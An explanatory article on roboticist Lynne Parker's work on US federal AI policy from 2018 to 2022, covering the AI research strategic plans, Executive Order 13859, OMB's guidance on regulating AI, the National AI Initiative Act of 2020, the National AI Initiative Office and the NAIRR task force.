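# Lynne Parker and White House AI Policy, 2018 to 2022

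## Parker's posts and the White House offices behind them

Lynne Parker is an American roboticist from the University of Tennessee who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) policy at the White House from August 2018 to August 2022, first under President Trump and then under President Biden. Throughout that time she held senior AI posts in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology and coordinates federal agencies' work in those fields. None of her posts gave her the authority to order agencies to act. During those four years, the president signed an executive order on AI, the White House told agencies how to approach regulating it, Congress passed a statute on federal AI work, and a new office opened to coordinate that work.

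### From robotics to research planning

Parker earned her doctorate in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her 1994 dissertation presented ALLIANCE, an architecture for cooperating robots that spreads control across the team instead of placing it in one central machine. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Lynne Parker Biography*, it was the world's first doctoral dissertation on multi-robot systems. She spent several years at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and joined the University of Tennessee's faculty in 2002. She founded a laboratory there for research on robot teams, sensor networks, machine learning and human-robot cooperation. She also served as associate dean and later interim dean of the engineering college.

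Parker moved into government in 2015. According to *Dr. Lynne Parker*, a profile by the think tank ITIF, she spent two years directing the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research. While in this post, she helped write the first federal plan for AI research.

In May 2016 the Obama administration announced a subcommittee on machine learning and AI under the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body through which the White House coordinates science policy across agencies. In June that subcommittee directed a second subcommittee, which coordinates federal research on networking and information technology (NITRD), to produce a research plan. Parker and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' advanced research arm, co-chaired the NITRD task force that wrote the plan. The task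 force's members came from the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and several other agencies. The council published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) that October.

The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the task force had to decide what such money was for when companies were investing heavily too. Its answer was that federal funds should go where industry was unlikely to put its own, above all into long-term research whose benefits no single firm can capture. The plan set seven priorities, which it called strategies:

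- long-term investment in AI research
- methods for people and AI systems to work together
- the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI
- the safety and security of AI systems
- shared public datasets and testing environments
- standards and benchmarks for measuring AI
- a better understanding of the research workforce the country needs

The plan closed with two recommendations, one for a framework to coordinate agencies' AI research and one for a study of the workforce. The first took until 2018. NITRD had no working group devoted to AI research in 2016, and the White House approved one on 27 June 2018, a decision NITRD presented as carrying out the plan. By then a different president was in office, and Parker was about to return to Washington.

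### What each office can compel

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon abolished the earlier White House arrangements for science advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023) sets out the director's statutory duties, which include advising the president, evaluating the federal research effort, and assisting with the budget. In practice, OSTP staff also carry information between agencies and help settle disputes over which agency leads on what. None of these roles includes the power to direct an agency or withhold its money.

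The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is much more powerful than OSTP. It prepares the president's budget proposal, and agencies have to bring their spending requests to it. It also issues memoranda that bind agencies and reviews significant draft regulations. The White House's *Office of Management and Budget* lists this review alongside budgeting and the oversight of agency management. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023), OMB has far broader duties than OSTP, and the president requested about $137 million and 533 full-time staff for it for fiscal year 2024, compared with just under $8 million and 42 staff for OSTP.

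The third body, the Select Committee on AI, dates from May 2018. Michael Kratsios, then deputy US chief technology officer, announced it at a summit with companies and academics (Vanian, 2018, *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force*). It is part of the National Science and Technology Council, and OSTP, NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) co-chair it. The council's charter directs the committee to facilitate planning, identify priorities, encourage agency programmes and coordinate with other committees. The committee can assign tasks to the groups beneath it but cannot make a department spend money.

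The committee's influence comes from its members. The charter gives seats to the heads of NSF and DARPA, the undersecretaries responsible for research at Defense and Energy, the Commerce undersecretary for standards, and two representatives of OMB. If these people agree on something, most of them can carry it out under their own authority. If one of them disagrees, the committee cannot overrule that person's agency. The committee also has no money of its own. The council gets no direct appropriation and relies on contributions from participating agencies, which are totaled in a document informally called the "Pass the Hat" report. In fiscal 2018 they came to about $18 million for all the council's coordinating work.

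The yearly budget shows where influence ends and authority begins. The Congressional Research Service breaks OSTP's part in it into four steps:

1. OSTP asks agencies for their research priorities, and OSTP and OMB then issue a joint memorandum setting out the administration's.
2. Agencies draw up their budgets. OSTP advises them as they do so, but it does not review the proposals before they go to OMB.
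3. OMB negotiates with the agencies. OSTP helps it check the proposals against the administration's priorities and comments on them.
4. The president, the OMB director and the cabinet decide.

The proposal then goes to Congress, which appropriates the money. OSTP can therefore give its views at every stage inside the executive branch, but the only decision it shares in is the wording of the first memorandum. Influence over that wording is useful. The memorandum for fiscal 2020, dated 31 July 2018, gave AI research a prominent place, and agencies had it when they began their budgets, although the government only "encouraged" them to use it.

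The useful work for someone in Parker's position was drafting text for others to sign, bringing agencies together, and persuading them before their positions hardened. Executive Order 13859 of 11 February 2019, which launched the American AI Initiative, took effect because the president signed it. OMB issued the resulting guidance on regulating AI as memorandum M-21-06 on 17 November 2020. Parker's slide presentation from April 2019, *Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence*, described the planned memorandum as one for OMB to issue "with OSTP and others", which is also a fair description of how her office generally exercised power.

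### Three titles in four years

Parker joined OSTP in August 2018 as assistant director for AI. Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) had named Jim Kurose as the holder of that post in June. Both had worked on the 2016 plan, when Kurose co-chaired the NITRD subcommittee.

OSTP was thinly staffed when Parker arrived. In 2018 its own payroll covered the equivalent of 19 full-time employees, the lowest in figures going back to 1993, and the Senate had not yet confirmed a director or a chief technology officer under Trump. OSTP added to its staff by borrowing people. Of its 71 workers in February 2020, 34 were on loan from other agencies, five were fellows and four had come under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets universities and other outside bodies lend staff to the government. Parker must have been one of those four, because an OSTP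 spokesperson said in FedScoop's *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker* that she was on such a loan from Tennessee for her entire four years.

In November 2019 Kratsios, by then confirmed as US chief technology officer, announced that Parker would become a deputy US chief technology officer, alongside Winter Casey. The promotion widened her field. Nextgov's *White House Builds Out Science and Tech Office* (2019) described the chief technology officer's team as leading the administration's work on quantum computing and 5G as well as AI. Her new post brought no new legal powers, because the statute provides for OSTP's director and up to four associate directors, one of whom may be the chief technology officer, and leaves every post below them to each administration. Nextgov also credited Parker with having "spearheaded" the administration's national AI strategy, which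 could mean the 2019 order, the research plan of the same year, or both.

Parker gained a third title in January 2021, when she became founding director of the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO). The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 (the 2020 Act) had required a White House office to coordinate federal AI activity. She remained deputy chief technology officer and stayed on when Biden took office that month. Biden had not nominated a chief technology officer by February 2023, so the post above hers had no confirmed holder for the last year and a half of her service. She also co-chaired the task force on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed shared facility to give researchers computing power and data they could not otherwise afford.

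Parker counted six years of government service, two at NSF and four at OSTP. The table lists her posts alongside the main documents of each period. She did not write all of them, and several had many authors.

| Post | Start | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Division director, NSF | 2015 | Research plan (October 2016) |
| Assistant director for AI, OSTP | August 2018 | The 2019 order (February 2019); research plan update (June 2019) |
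| Deputy US chief technology officer | November 2019 | The OMB guidance (November 2020) |
| Director, NAIIO | January 2021 | Interim report of the NAIRR task force (May 2022) |

### How the 2019 research plan came about

In August 2018, the month Parker arrived, the administration directed the Select Committee to update the 2016 research plan. In September, NITRD's coordination office, acting for the committee, asked the public which of the plan's seven strategies needed revising or replacing. It received nearly 50 responses from researchers, professional societies, civil society groups and individuals. Agencies that fund or perform AI research made their own assessments.

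The Select Committee considered a summary of the responses at its second meeting, on 30 November 2018. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) records that the committee then instructed the two groups below it. One was the subcommittee on machine learning and AI, whose members were senior officials with authority over AI research budgets and which was formally responsible for keeping the plan current. The other was the new NITRD working group of programme managers and technical experts. The drafting took place below the Select Committee, but all three bodies reviewed the input. The finished text went out as a Select Committee report, with a cover letter from Kratsios dated 21 June 2019.

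Parker's exact share of the work is harder to determine. Kurose, as assistant director for AI, had led the subcommittee with officials from NSF, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Energy Department. If the assistant director automatically held that role, Parker helped lead the group responsible for the plan. Federal News Network, which interviewed her in August 2022, wrote only that she "helped update" the strategy.

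Much of the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) came from the task force Parker had co-chaired. The plan reprinted the original wording of all seven strategies and placed a shaded box of new material above each. The box on human-AI collaboration gave more attention to the future of work, the box on safety to robust and trustworthy systems, and the box on standards to technical standards and supporting tools. The plan also added an eighth strategy, on government partnerships with industry, universities and international allies, because many respondents had pointed to the fast growth of privately funded research.

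Kratsios wrote in his letter that no one had called for removing any of the seven strategies. This is weak evidence that the plan was sound, because many of the respondents worked in the field, and researchers rarely ask the government to fund less research. The comments seem to have led the drafters to add material more than to reconsider what they already had.

The plan had little force of its own. Kratsios acknowledged that it did "not define specific research agendas" for agencies and offered only an expectation for the federal portfolio as a whole. It also deliberately left out regulation, and an agency that neglected one of the eight strategies broke no rule. Any pressure on agencies came mainly from the 2019 order, whose first directive was for agencies to prioritise AI research in their annual budgets. The plan described the kinds of AI research the White House had in mind, and OSTP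 could point to both documents when it advised OMB on an agency's proposal.

It is difficult to say whether the plan changed what agencies funded. Under long-term research, the update lists programmes that agencies had started since 2016, including DARPA's AI Next campaign (a $2 billion effort, according to Parker's slides) and joint funding schemes between NSF and other agencies. These programmes fit the plan, but DARPA and NSF had their own reasons to invest in AI in those years, so the list doesn't show whether the plan prompted them. In November 2018 the Select Committee had discussed ways to track the plan's implementation. In May 2023 the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, was still urging OSTP to develop ways to track agencies' joint progress in science and technology generally. Parker thought the plan's effect was considerable. She told Federal News Network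 that the strategy had "kicked off a lot of federal and national activity in AI", and she pointed to the plans that agencies had since written and were carrying out.

The Biden administration kept relevant text from both earlier versions in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), so wording from Parker's 2016 task force was still in use under a third president. In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked in the Federal Register (2025) for public comments on a new version, which would align the research plan with a broader AI Action Plan.

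## The 2019 executive order and the guidance on regulating AI

The 2019 order backed the research plan and also committed the White House to telling agencies how to approach regulating AI. There is fairly good evidence that Parker helped shape the order, but weaker evidence that she had a part in the regulatory guidance.

According to *Lynne E Parker (Dr)*, a biography from her time as assistant director carried by the International Institute of Communications, a communications policy forum, she "helped lead the development" of the order and was overseeing its implementation. The wording probably came from her own office, so it is not an outside judgement, but it fits what she was doing in public. On 4 December 2018, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Arrives This Spring*, she told a conference that a national AI strategy was coming. She expected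 it to cover research priorities, the workforce and the protection of America's technological lead, all of which became parts of the order.

No equivalent statement seems to exist for the OMB guidance. OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed it, and OMB's regulatory review arm, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), ran the public consultation. Parker acted as its spokesperson, explaining the planned memorandum to an audience in October 2019 and presenting the draft to reporters in January 2020. As the White House's lead official on AI, she probably contributed to the text, but how much is unknown.

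### What the order required

The White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) put the Select Committee in charge of coordinating the initiative. It also left the committee's co-chairs to decide which bodies counted as "implementing agencies" and so had duties under most of the order's provisions, an arrangement that later caused trouble.

The executive order directed agencies that perform or fund research to prioritise AI research but set no figure, requiring only that they budget an "appropriate" amount. Each year, within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, agencies also had to send OMB and OSTP a list of the programmes involved and the estimated spending on each. The reporting requirement was stricter, because an agency could call almost any sum appropriate but still had to disclose it.

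All agencies had to review their data and models for material that outside AI researchers could use, subject to privacy and security protections. OMB had 90 days to ask the public which federal datasets needed better access or quality. Six agencies, including the Energy Department and NASA, had to give AI work priority when they allocated time on their powerful computers.

The order gave NIST 180 days to plan how the government would take part in writing technical standards for reliable and trustworthy AI. The plan had to cover the government's most urgent needs and the standards bodies that agencies should join. Parker explained in Nextgov's *Building the Public's Trust in AI Is Key to Coming Guidance* (2019) that the government wanted trustworthy AI but had no agreed standard for recognising it. NIST published the plan on 9 August 2019, a day before the deadline, and OMB later told agencies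 to follow it when they worked on AI standards.

The order's workforce provisions required agencies that award educational grants to consider AI a priority within their existing fellowship and service programmes and to give preference to American citizens where the law allowed. The order also gave the president's national security adviser 120 days to organise an action plan for protecting America's advantage in AI from foreign rivals, and it allowed the plan to be secret.

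The 2019 order came with no new money, because an executive order cannot appropriate funds, and this one was explicitly "subject to the availability of appropriations". An agency that wanted to spend more on AI had to take the money from something else or persuade Congress to provide more. The order likewise only rearranged the computing time and fellowships that agencies already had.

### Fifteen months late

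Section 6 of the order dealt with regulation. It gave OMB 180 days to issue guidance to agencies, and OMB had to publish a draft for comment within that time. Once the final version was issued, agencies with regulatory powers had 180 days to review those powers and send OMB a plan for acting consistently with the guidance.

| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NIST standards plan | 10 August 2019 | Published 9 August 2019 |
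| Draft OMB guidance | Before the final version | Released 7 January 2020 |
| Final OMB guidance | 10 August 2019 | Issued 17 November 2020 |
| Agency AI plans | 17 May 2021 | Five found online by November 2022 |

When Parker described the guidance in October 2019, it was already two months late, and neither she nor Kratsios would give a release date. OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) set a deadline of 13 March 2020 for public comments on the draft. Vought signed the final text eight months later, two weeks after Trump lost the election.

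The delay mattered because the agencies' deadline for their AI plans depended on when OMB finished the guidance. The plans were due four months into Biden's term. If OMB had met its own deadline, they would have been due in February 2020, with almost a year of Trump's term left.

### What OMB told regulators

OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) covers AI that people and companies develop and use outside the federal government. It focuses on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn from data to do specific tasks. Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 covered the government's own use of AI. It set out nine principles for agencies and required them to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses.

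The ten principles overlap a good deal. Multichannel News' *CES 2020* (2020) reported three aims behind them, and they divide among those aims roughly like this:

- **Public engagement:** public trust in AI; public participation in rulemaking; scientific integrity and the quality of information.
- **Restraint in regulating:** risk assessment and management; benefits and costs; flexibility; coordination between agencies.
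- **Trustworthy AI:** fairness and non-discrimination; disclosure and transparency; safety and security.

On risk assessment, OMB told agencies to compare the risk from an AI application with the risk without it. If the application reduces risk overall, regulations "presumably should permit" it. Agencies would therefore compare a driverless car that sometimes crashes with human drivers. OMB also told agencies to avoid any precautionary approach that held AI to an "impossibly high standard" and so denied society the benefits of AI.

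Parker had made the same argument 13 months earlier, in October 2019, when she told an audience that people already make biased decisions, so "we don't want to hold AI systems to an unreasonable level of perfection". The resemblance is the best hint that she influenced the text, but she may just as well have been describing a position that OMB and OSTP had already agreed on.

The comparison is sensible but limited, because an average can improve while some people end up worse off, and a machine can repeat one mistake thousands of times where human mistakes vary. OMB partly allowed for this by telling agencies to consider who bears the costs and whether AI would change the type of errors, but it gave no rule for weighing a better average against a worse result for a particular group.

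Before writing a rule, agencies were to consider less restrictive options. They could issue guidance for a sector, grant waivers for pilot projects, rely on voluntary industry standards, promote voluntary frameworks for managing risk, or take no action. OMB added that agencies working with industry must not help established firms shut out competitors.

In a short passage, OMB said agencies may use their authority against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" state laws that prevent a national market. Where a uniform standard was not essential, it suggested that agencies consider leaving the matter alone. Speaking to Federal News Network and other reporters in January 2020, an administration official cited local bans on facial recognition as an example of the state and local laws at issue, saying they might make it illegal for civil servants to unlock their work phones. In December 2025,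 the second Trump administration issued an order on a national AI policy framework, aimed at state laws. The order appears on the government's site *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*.

The technical appendix is more cautious than the main text. In it, OMB acknowledged that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent" and cause unintended harm to safety or civil rights. For higher-risk systems, it told agencies to consider backups and ways to limit a system's capabilities and to detect and correct its failures.

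It is debatable how binding all this was. Kratsios had promised a document with "legal force", and he told reporters in January 2020 that agencies would have to show the White House that their proposed rules met all ten principles. Under the softer final wording, agencies "should take into consideration" the principles, consistent with law. MIT Technology Review reported at the draft stage that agencies would have to explain their proposals to OSTP, which could not veto them. R. David Edelman of MIT told the magazine that OSTP was trying to create a "regulatory sieve". In the final version, OIRA does this screening as part of its existing review of significant draft rules.

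It was also somewhat unclear whether the guidance applied to independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. A White House official told Multichannel News that the draft did not bind them but that they would probably follow it voluntarily. OMB addressed the final memorandum to them too, but only "to the extent permitted by law".

### How an agency would apply it

Parker's team gave reporters two examples of rules the guidance would affect, one on AI-enabled drones and one on medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might, for example, consider a rule for software that looks for tumours in lung scans.

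The FDA would first state what problem the rule would solve and why its existing powers over medical devices were not enough. It might argue that hospitals cannot judge the software's accuracy before they buy it. That would qualify as a market failure, because OMB's examples include unequal information between buyers and sellers.

The FDA would next compare the software with doctors working alone. If doctors miss 20 tumours in every 100 and the software misses 15 (invented figures), the presumption would be to allow the software. But the FDA would also have to check whether it raised more false alarms or did worse for patients who rarely appeared in its training data. Either problem could justify conditions on its use.

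If the FDA still wanted a rule, OMB's preference for flexibility would favour setting a minimum accuracy on representative test scans rather than prescribing how to build the software. The agency would have to consider whether a pilot scheme or an industry standard could achieve the same result. It would then estimate the costs and benefits of each alternative and consult the public. If the draft counted as significant, OIRA would review it and make sure other interested agencies could comment.

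Agencies would have done much of this anyway. A 1993 executive order already required them to weigh costs and benefits, and OMB described its principles as reflecting longstanding practice. The main additions specific to AI were the comparison of outcomes with and without the system and the instruction to assess a rule's effect on AI innovation.

### Engler's objections

Reactions to the draft had been mixed. Brookings' *New White House AI principles reach beyond economic and security considerations* welcomed the attention to public engagement, discrimination and transparency. An Associated Press story in the Sentinel Colorado predicted that the principles would be too vague to satisfy people worried about automated decisions on mortgages and jobs. Parker answered that the principles were "intentionally high-level" so that each agency could adapt them to its field.

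Alex Engler reviewed the final version in December 2020 in Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*. He approved of several parts of it, including the sector-by-sector approach, the focus on higher-risk systems and the decision to treat government use separately. But he objected that OMB had written at length about removing barriers to AI without giving comparable space to AI harms such as systematic discrimination, corporate surveillance and the loss of legal recourse.

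The text mostly supports him. It opens with innovation and growth, and has a section on reducing barriers to AI but no matching section on harms. Engler also objected to OMB's remark that many AI applications "do not necessarily raise novel issues", because many others do. OMB has a partial defence, because in the appendix it discusses AI's "unique characteristics", including the difficulty of understanding how some systems reach decisions, and tells agencies that existing ways of assessing risk may need to change.

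Engler's most serious charge was that OMB had turned the ten principles into a checklist that agencies must complete before they could regulate, which suggested an intent to prevent new rules. He quoted an instruction that agencies should consider new regulation only after deciding, "in light of the foregoing section", that it was necessary. That section covers encouraging innovation and growth, and the principles come after it. The requirement is therefore not quite the one Engler described, but the correction hardly helps OMB, because an agency must satisfy itself on innovation before it reaches fairness or safety.

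Engler also feared that OIRA's small staff lacked the expertise to review AI rules and would only slow them down. OMB promised consultation between agencies but no extra staff. Engler thought the most valuable part of the guidance might be the agency AI plans, which the incoming Biden appointees could use to prepare better regulation.

### Few agencies produced plans

That hope was mostly not met. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked whether the government had carried out the 2019 order, Executive Order 13960 and the AI in Government Act of 2020, which concerns agencies' own use of AI. The three Stanford researchers split these laws into 45 requirements and searched public sources for evidence on each in October and November 2022. They gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when a requirement was ambiguous.

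The "implemented" and "not implemented" headings in the paper's summary table appear to be swapped, because the table's totals match the text only if the headings are reversed. The table here corrects them.

| Law | Implemented | Could not verify | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 order | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Executive Order 13960 | 13% | 75% | 13% |
| AI in Government Act | 17% | 17% | 67% |
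| All 45 requirements | 27% | 58% | 16% |

The 27% total corresponds to 12 requirements, although the text gives 11. On these figures, the 2019 order did better than the other two laws. Lawrence and colleagues credited agencies with making AI a research priority in their budgets, for example, because the government now publishes yearly figures on AI research spending. Those figures show that agencies reported their spending, but they don't show that the order increased it. The large unverifiable share is unsurprising because many of the order's duties were to "consider" something, which an agency can do without leaving a public record.

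The agency AI plans were easier to check, because OMB had supplied a template and told agencies to post their plans online. But OMB had not said which agencies had to write a plan. The researchers asked a member of the Select Committee and got no answer, so they drew up their own list of 41: the cabinet-level departments and agencies, 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). They found plans from five (12%): USAID, the Environmental Protection Agency and the departments of Energy, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services.

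Even those five varied widely. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section, and its web page *M-21-06* (August 2021) states only that the department has no information to offer. The health department listed 11 statutes that gave it direct or indirect power over AI, 12 priority uses, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned regulatory actions. It had already been working on an AI strategy, and the FDA, which is part of the department, had an action plan for AI in medical devices. The Transportation Department posted nothing, although it oversees aviation and car safety and the White House had used its drone rules as a leading example.

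Some of the 41 agencies may have had no duty to file, and others may have sent OMB a plan without posting it. That doesn't excuse the White House, which could have published a list of the agencies it expected to comply. Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise and leadership, made worse by unclear instructions. They also say agencies may have paid less attention to policies issued late in a presidency, which is plausible here given the timing. Parker was still at the White House in May 2021, by then running the NAIIO, but the plans went to OMB and her office could not compel agencies to write them.

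A later Stanford study, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), suggests that agencies can meet such a deadline when someone presses them. In 2024 OMB, under the Biden administration, made a similar demand, telling agencies to publish plans for managing their own use of AI and to appoint chief AI officers. Of 35 large agencies, 30 (86%) published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. Comparing this with the earlier 12% overstates the improvement, since the later figure leaves out smaller agencies, and describing one's own software is easier than reviewing one's legal powers over an industry. Still, the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it.

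### Is the guidance still in force?

OMB does not appear to have withdrawn the guidance, but its status in 2026 is uncertain. The order behind it still seems to be in force, because in September 2025 the Government Accountability Office included it among the sources of agencies' current AI requirements. No title in the White House's list of OMB memoranda from January 2025 to June 2026 mentions rescinding M-21-06, but a memorandum can cancel an earlier one without mentioning it in the title, and the list does not cover the Biden years.

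The newer AI memoranda concern AI inside government rather than the regulation of AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the subject, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. Executive Order 13960 has had a more lasting effect. Congress wrote its inventory requirement into law in 2022, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites the order as a basis for the yearly inventories.

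The agency AI plans never got that kind of backing. In its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that September, OSTP asked the public to identify federal rules that hold back AI. OMB had used its template to ask agencies for much the same list more than four years earlier.

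## The 2020 Act and the National AI Initiative Office

Congress was not involved in the 2019 order or the OMB guidance. The 2020 Act gave parts of the administration's AI policy a basis in law and required the White House to create the office that Parker ran for her last 19 months in Washington. The Act covers research, education, technical standards and coordination, but not how agencies should regulate AI companies.

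### A law passed over a veto

A stand-alone version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), reached the House on 12 March 2020. Congress later added the proposal to the annual defence authorisation act, which often carries unrelated measures. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech's *AI Update Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), the AI provisions also built on separate bills about NIST's AI work and a NAIRR task force.

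Trump vetoed the defence act in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. The House voted 322 to 87 to override the veto on 28 December, and the Senate did the same on 1 January 2021 by 81 to 13. Nextgov's *White House Launches 'Central Hub' for Artificial Intelligence Research and Policymaking* (2021) notes that this was the first veto override of his presidency. Eleven days later, the White House presented the AI provisions as a sign of "strong bipartisan support for the Administration's longstanding effort".

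The Act gave a legal basis to several existing White House policies, including regular updates to the research plan, the research institutes and the yearly count of AI research spending. Parker had worked on the plan and the 2019 order, so her work influenced the Act at least indirectly, though the text names no individual and doesn't mention the order. Congress added an outside advisory committee and a duty to consult civil rights and disability rights organisations, but left out the order's section on regulation, so the OMB guidance gained no support from the Act.

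### What a statute adds to an order

A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing the 2020 Act would take another act of Congress. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, from October 2023, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 23 January, he signed a new AI order that borrowed its definition of AI from the 2020 Act, as the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* show. The Act defines AI as a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. However, the initiative established by the Act ends on 1 January 2031.

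Congress also set duties and deadlines and required reports on them. For example, the committee coordinating the initiative must send 15 congressional committees a breakdown of AI spending each year. The Act has no penalty for missing a deadline, but members of Congress can question officials about its requirements.

Congress normally funds a programme in two stages. It first authorises a sum, which approves the programme and suggests a level of funding, and then appropriates money in a separate law. Agencies can spend only what Congress appropriates, which may be far less. The U.S. Code shows that the Act only authorised about $391 million for NIST over five years, but Inside Global Tech mistakenly wrote that Congress had "appropriated $400 million".

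| Agency | Authorised for 2021 | Authorised for 2025 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $868 million | $1,055 million | $4.80 billion |
| Energy Department | $200 million | $262 million | $1.15 billion |
| NIST | $64 million | $94 million | $391 million |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| NAIIO | None | None | None |

The total is about $6.35 billion. Even if Congress had appropriated all of it, some would not have been new spending, because NSF and the Energy Department were already paying for AI research.

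### How the parts fit together

The Act created or confirmed six main bodies and programs. The table is based on the text of the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) and the section on NIST.

| Part | Who is responsible | What Congress required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIIO | A director appointed by OSTP's director | Support, outreach and a point of contact | None |
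| Interagency committee | OSTP's director and a rotating co-chair | A strategic plan for AI | 1 January 2023, then at least every three years |
| National AI Advisory Committee | The commerce secretary, who appoints the members | Reports to the president and Congress | 1 January 2022, then at least every three years |
| Research institutes | NSF, with other agencies | Five-year awards, if money is available | None |
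| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST's director | Voluntary guidance | 1 January 2023 |
| NAIRR task force | The directors of OSTP and NSF | An interim and a final report | 12 months after its members' appointment, then six months later |

The interagency committee has the central role. It writes the strategic plan, including goals and ways to measure progress, and proposes a coordinated AI budget to OMB each year. The advisory committee's outside experts judge whether the initiative is meeting those goals, and the interagency committee must consider their advice. The NAIIO supports both committees.

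The coordinated budget gave the White House's science staff slightly more influence. OSTP had previously commented on agencies' budget proposals one at a time. The Act required a committee that OSTP co-chaired to propose a balance across all of them, but OMB could still reject the committee's proposal and Congress could ignore it.

The White House gave the role of interagency committee to the existing Select Committee, with an updated charter dated 5 January 2021. Under the Act, the second co-chair rotates each year among Commerce, NSF and Energy. This excludes DARPA, which had co-chaired the Select Committee since 2018. Congress also barred anyone working on the initiative from directing intelligence activities.

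### The NAIIO at work

Trump's OSTP opened the NAIIO on 12 January 2021, eight days before the Biden administration took office, and appointed Parker as its founding director. Biden's OSTP kept her in the post. The White House's *Key Strategic Documents* records the opening date. FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House* named Parker as founding director when it reported the opening, as did ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021), a bulletin from a society of AI researchers, on 16 January.

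The Act gives the office's director four duties:

- provide technical and administrative support to the interagency and advisory committees
- serve as the contact point on federal AI work for agencies, companies, universities, state governments and others
- consult the public regularly, including civil rights and disability rights organisations
- help agencies across the government use the technology and expertise that the initiative produces

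The White House charged the office with "overseeing and implementing" the national AI strategy, a broader role than the law provided. Congress had assigned the strategic plan to the interagency committee, and according to ACM SIGAI, the Select Committee would oversee Parker's office. Kratsios's description of the NAIIO as a "central hub" was closer to the law.

Congress said the NAIIO should have "sufficient staff", including people on loan from other agencies, but gave no number. For funding, OSTP's director was to estimate the office's costs each year and send Congress the estimate with an agreed summary of what each agency would contribute. The office therefore depended on the goodwill of the agencies it was supposed to coordinate, much as the National Science and Technology Council already did.

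When Parker left in August 2022, the most substantial product of her work under the Act was the NAIRR task force's interim report. A third version of the research plan was in preparation. She expected it by the end of the year, in time for the Act's deadline, but it came out in 2023.

She also saw progress inside the agencies. AI.gov listed more than 20 agency strategies and similar documents. She told Federal News Network that the Office of Personnel Management was working on a job category for AI specialists and that the General Services Administration had added an AI track to its fellowship programme. These are signs of activity, but other agencies did the work, and it's hard to tell how much the NAIIO contributed. Counting strategies also tends to overstate progress, since few regulators had posted the AI plans that OMB asked for.

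### A shared computer for researchers

The idea behind the NAIRR was that AI research had become too expensive for most of the people who might do it. Parker told Federal News Network that the routes into the field were "too often accessible only by a limited few researchers", typically at large technology companies, well-funded universities or national laboratories. She wanted to open up access partly because she believed the United States could keep its lead in AI research only if it drew on talent from outside those institutions.

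Under the Act's definition, both researchers and students would have access to computing power, public datasets ready for use in AI, educational tools and user support. A biologist at a small college, for example, might log in through a single portal, find government crop images already sorted and labelled, and train a model to spot plant disease without buying hardware or moving the data.

Congress created a task force to investigate whether the NAIRR was feasible and advisable and to produce a plan for building it, but did not create the NAIRR itself. Congress had to some extent prejudged the question, since the task force had to deliver the plan whatever it concluded.

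The task force had 12 members, four each from the interagency committee, universities and private organisations. The directors of OSTP and NSF were to co-chair it or choose others to do so, and Parker co-chaired it for OSTP. The outside members received travel expenses but no pay, and agencies lent the staff.

Congress required the task force to specify in its plan which agency or organisation would run the NAIRR, who would decide how to allocate its resources, and how the government would pay for it over time. The task force also had to describe the computing, data and user support required, recommend ways to overcome the barriers that kept researchers from getting good government data, and assess the system's security, privacy and civil rights requirements. The Act listed whom the task force should consult, including the director of national intelligence, the Justice Department, industry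 and civil rights organisations.

The task force issued its interim report in May 2022, which made the final report due that November. Parker co-chaired the group until she left in August. The final report came out in January 2023, about two months late.

The Act directed the task force to consider partnerships with the private sector, and the large cloud companies were obvious candidates to supply computing power. But a company that did so might gain access to data about the researchers using its machines, or to the material they uploaded. The NAIRR could then strengthen the firms whose advantage Parker wanted to reduce. The Act dealt with this only in part, by requiring the task force to assess privacy and recommend controls on access. Real protection would have to come from the system's design and the contracts with suppliers.

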